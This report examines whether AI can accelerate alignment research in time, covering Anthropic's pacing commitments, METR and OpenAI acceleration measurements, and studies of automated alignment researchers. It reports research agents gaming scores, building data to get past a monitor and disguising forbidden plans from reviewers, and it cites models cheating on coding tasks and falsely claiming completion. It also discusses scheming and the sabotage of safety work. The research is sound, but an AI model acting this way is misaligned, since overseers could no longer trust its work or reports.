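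On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The declaration did not by itself require a pause. Anthropic's plan for this stage is to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

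Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of the time. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Finnveden's view that a slow-down is most valuable near the end. But the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Limiting the pace of progress would require other companies and governments to act too.

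On 30 November, Anthropic made a more direct commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. This is a small voluntary version of what Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer and that Anthropic had also delayed its next model. Amodei still rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable.

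The rule gives alignment a short head start, because Anthropic can use the new model for alignment research during those 14 days. In that time, the hypothetical team of 230 alignment researchers from the earlier calculation, with humans still doing 5% of the work, could complete at most about 176 researcher-years, compared with about nine without AI. That would be valuable, but Anthropic has not promised to devote its chips to alignment during the wait, and its older models can still help with capabilities research.

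Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, the six waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with safety research. Because the US lead over China is much shorter, the group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The disagreement with Amodei is largely about how much alignment research the world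 needs. An extra year might be enough if today's models can help solve most of the problem, but it would be far too little if the hardest parts still depend on slow human work.

### What follows for funders

Finnveden gave no separate advice to funders, so any lesson for them has to be inferred from what he told developers. The clearest lesson is to pay early for things that AI cannot produce quickly later. Agreements between labs and ways to verify them are good candidates. Anthropic's conditional promises depend on good evidence about its competitors, and independent evaluators could supply some of it. The company also says that outside reviewers should not get all their revenue from AI companies, so philanthropic funders could provide some of it.

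*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* makes more specific proposals. It is a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The author distinguished between automating procedures that people have already designed and automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. Labs could already automate many procedures, such as generating tests for new models or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The author was much more sceptical that current systems could do original research, but thought people could prepare for systems that can.

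As AI does more of the work of carrying out research, people will spend more of their time choosing projects and judging results. The author therefore suggests that researchers in some fields spend a meaningful part of their time writing detailed proposals for AI to carry out. This works best for research that splits into many parallel projects. Researchers may have to choose among thousands of proposals without time to understand each one, so they would also need measures of progress that AI systems cannot easily game. Funders could support shared collections of problems and measures that would be useful to every lab.

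*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* also suggests that funders could ask of almost any technical proposal whether a billion dollars' worth of computing power could make it produce predictably more safety. Methods that pass this test could use a sudden supply of AI labour. The author expects future AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, and hopes only for a head start of at least a few months or years. More capable AI may not speed up changes to physical security, workplace norms or support from company leaders, so work on those should also start early.

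Whether funders should eventually pay for people or computing power depends heavily on how many tokens a model needs to match one second of a researcher's work, a number Finnveden made up. At 100 tokens per second of research, a year of eight-hour days takes about a billion tokens, which would cost about $10,500 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. At 1,000 tokens, the same year would cost $105,000, which may be no cheaper than hiring someone. Research measuring how much useful alignment work current models can safely do would therefore be worth funding now, and Finnveden asked for better analysis of this.

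Saving most of their money for later would be risky for funders even if AI made research very cheap, because a lab trying to protect its lead might keep its best models to itself just when outside researchers most needed them. Funders could try to negotiate access in advance. They would also have reason to keep paying for human research on problems where AI may not help in time, which fits Finnveden's warning against relying on large speed-ups.

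## Whether alignment research speeds up in time and whether its results can be trusted

The sceptics' strongest case starts from the fact that success is harder to measure in alignment research than in capabilities research. Developers can usually tell from test scores whether an experiment made a model more capable. To judge whether a model is safe, they need to know how it would behave with real power, and they can't find out by giving it real power. AI will probably speed up research first where success is easy to measure, which favours capabilities research. When AI is applied to alignment research, it may fill the field with work that looks good but that nobody can check.

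Extra labour is little use if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, as leogao wrote on the AI Alignment Forum. In that case, the 690,000 researcher-months in the corrected version of Finnveden's estimate would contribute very little. But leogao also conceded that capabilities are not perfectly measurable, since developers tune models to tests until the scores become less informative. Alignment and capabilities therefore differ in how measurable they are only by degree, but the difference could still be large enough to make AI's help with alignment late or untrustworthy.

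### Which research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast which areas of AI research will be the first to move ten times as fast as they do today. The order could matter a great deal. If capabilities research reached that speed two years before alignment research sped up at all, it would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace while alignment research made two.

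The forecaster picked five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI can speed up the work more easily. After skimming papers from each area, the forecaster combined their judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to produce the scores. The table shows the average across the five areas of each type.

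| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
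| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Software that turns models into agents scores highest (7.35) and alignment theory lowest (4.04), but the scores for capabilities and safety research overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and methods for controlling models that may be misaligned (5.78) both score higher than better pre-training algorithms (5.37), which take a lot of computing power to develop.

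Feedback and computing power influence the result most. Feedback favors capabilities research, while computing power favors safety research. If safety research had feedback as good as capabilities research has, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06. The gap would also disappear if the forecaster had given computing power a weight of 5.4 instead of 2.5. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise, was quite unsure of the weights, and left out human bottlenecks and how well the work can be done in parallel. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about which comes first, but it is a good reason to look for alignment problems where feedback can be improved.

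### What METR and OpenAI have measured

The evidence on capabilities research is better. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

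The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

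OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how well the company's agents do on different kinds of research task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. None of these figures measures success at alignment research, and METR's index tracks what models can do, regardless of the purpose of the research behind them.

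Finnveden's threshold was a threefold speed-up of alignment research, after which he expected superintelligence within years or months. METR's twofold figure is hard to compare with this because models improve through extra chips as well as research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's figure to estimate researchers' contribution. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

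If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

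If AI gave alignment researchers the same tenfold boost, and their work depended on experiments to the same extent, alignment research would move about √10, or 3.2, times as fast, just above Finnveden's threshold. The speed-up would be larger if alignment research needs less computing power, as it may. But much of alignment research is harder to check, so AI may add less useful labour. These measurements suggest that Finnveden's dangerous period may have begun for capabilities research, but they don't show that alignment research is getting a matching benefit.

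OpenAI's figures support a more modest view. If the two-to-four-hour tasks were typical of all research, and agents did 46% of it instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go at most 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Agents can also help with tasks they don't finish, so this is only a rough guide.

David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, has made a forecast that depends on the kind of work being delegated. In the moderate version, by mid-2027 researchers will be able to delegate open-ended empirical machine learning tasks that take about a week, but not a full research cycle. Much alignment research consists of such experiments, though people would still have to choose them and interpret the results.

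### What automated alignment researchers have done

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on automated alignment researchers, by Wen and colleagues, the agents were given a score to optimise, similar to the one OpenAI used in its weak-to-strong research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that humans had designed this measure, and they expect agents to invent new measures and research questions only at a later stage of automation. Later researchers also cite the project as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating, which would make their results harder to trust.

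A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to repair, including deception, flattery of users, made-up claims and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a training method, tried the method on a small open model for about 30 minutes using one chip, then read the scores and began again. The copies shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings.

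The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

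The agents made progress on all ten faults. The top-ranked method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of particular tests. However, when agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

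For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing ideas, 30 in total, for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't change their performance, which suggests that they don't need experts to suggest an approach on problems like these.

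The agents' lower cost may matter more than whether they outperformed the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working 48 hours each cost $960, less than the $1,200 one person earns in an eight-hour day.

The study also tested, on a small scale, Finnveden's hope that each generation of AI could help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is less reliable than those on the small models because the agent was optimising for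 the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The audit also covered only the ten faults, so the new version could have been much worse than the released one in other ways.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only the resubmissions came near the top of the rankings, and none became a reported result.

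Those numbers are reassuring only if the monitoring worked. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so a trick the model does not classify as cheating could have passed every check. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that one that tried harder might manipulate the scoring.

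The August study weakens the claim that AI can't do useful alignment research, but it does much less to address the worry that this research will speed up too late. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but more serious faults may appear only when a model works independently for days. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research on such faults to improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents also couldn't look for a fault that nobody had yet turned into a benchmark.

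### How honest work could produce a false sense of safety

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned that automated research could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe. They set aside scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a hidden aim, and assumed that the agents were not trying to sabotage anything.

Their argument turns on how easily people can judge a piece of work. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards of success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people can judge some of them well, such as whether a picture shows a bus. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these, and that they affect the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Such an assessment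 could go wrong as follows:

1. Researchers can't safely test whether a very capable model would cause a disaster, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Someone has to judge what those substitutes show about the real model. If people get this wrong in a consistent way, agents trained on human approval will learn to get it wrong too.
3. Reviewers catch the errors they are good at spotting. The errors that survive are the ones that look right to humans, and more training on human approval makes them harder to find.
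4. The agents share weights and training data, so they may repeat an error across many papers.
5. Whoever combines the papers counts them as separate pieces of evidence and becomes far too confident.
6. The developer deploys the model, which then helps to write the safety assessment of its successor.

A made-up example shows how much the fifth step can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, those odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, and another thousand papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

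This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a lot of AI labour. A coalition could use its lead to produce thousands of studies and learn little more than it would from a few good ones. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to think more alike than human researchers who trained in different places, though Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that humans share assumptions too. The copies can also make mistakes that few humans would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

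There is some evidence that current models will present bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those failures are fairly easy to catch because the right answer is known. The claim that subtler errors will survive human review in alignment research still rests mostly on argument, since nobody can count the errors reviewers have missed.

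Other sciences have recovered from widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but the field abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on being corrected this way, because the experiment that exposes the mistake might be a catastrophe. Finnveden's plan partly addresses this problem, since researchers can learn from a wrong assessment with little harm while models are too weak to take over. This no longer holds once a new model is so dangerous that a single wrong assessment of it could be catastrophic.

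### Starting with the research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposed a way to begin without first solving the hardest problems of judgement. He divided research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score improved. In what he called normal science, they can test ideas with experiments or check them with formal methods such as mathematics. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

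Carlsmith thought a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging, and that labs should automate it first and use the extra labour to improve the methods for judging everything else. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, on signs of scheming, and on how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones that the researchers know the answers to. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems that are harder still.

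Researchers can judge how an AI produces its work as well as the work itself. A manager who can catch a programmer's honest mistakes may still miss bugs the programmer hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the programmer. Carlsmith's route depends heavily on detecting or preventing scheming for the same reason, because a scheming model could behave well on every problem that people can check and sabotage its work on the rest.

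He also saw some reassurance about whether alignment research will speed up in time. AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests hinders capabilities research too, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these problems, and their own progress may be slower until they do. But a hidden error in a safety assessment could have irreversible consequences, while one in capabilities research may just waste a training run. Companies might also automate capabilities research so quickly that the fixes come too late for alignment.

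The August study supports the first part of Carlsmith's proposal. Its agents cheaply did number-go-up research on faults that people already knew how to measure, but the study did not show that such work can make conceptual research trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues think that problem is still unsolved, because people may misjudge whether a model's good behaviour on checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones. Existing scalable oversight methods help by breaking a hard question into easier ones, but they have no good way to combine the answers when those answers share hidden assumptions.

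Researchers can test part of this disagreement now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge and other people can't. If non-experts with AI help reach the experts' conclusions, even when the evidence is full of hidden connections, that is some reason to think people could supervise research beyond their own ability. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known but weren't in that data. In another proposal, one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. Labs could then estimate how many planted errors their reviewers miss, though unplanted errors might be harder to find.
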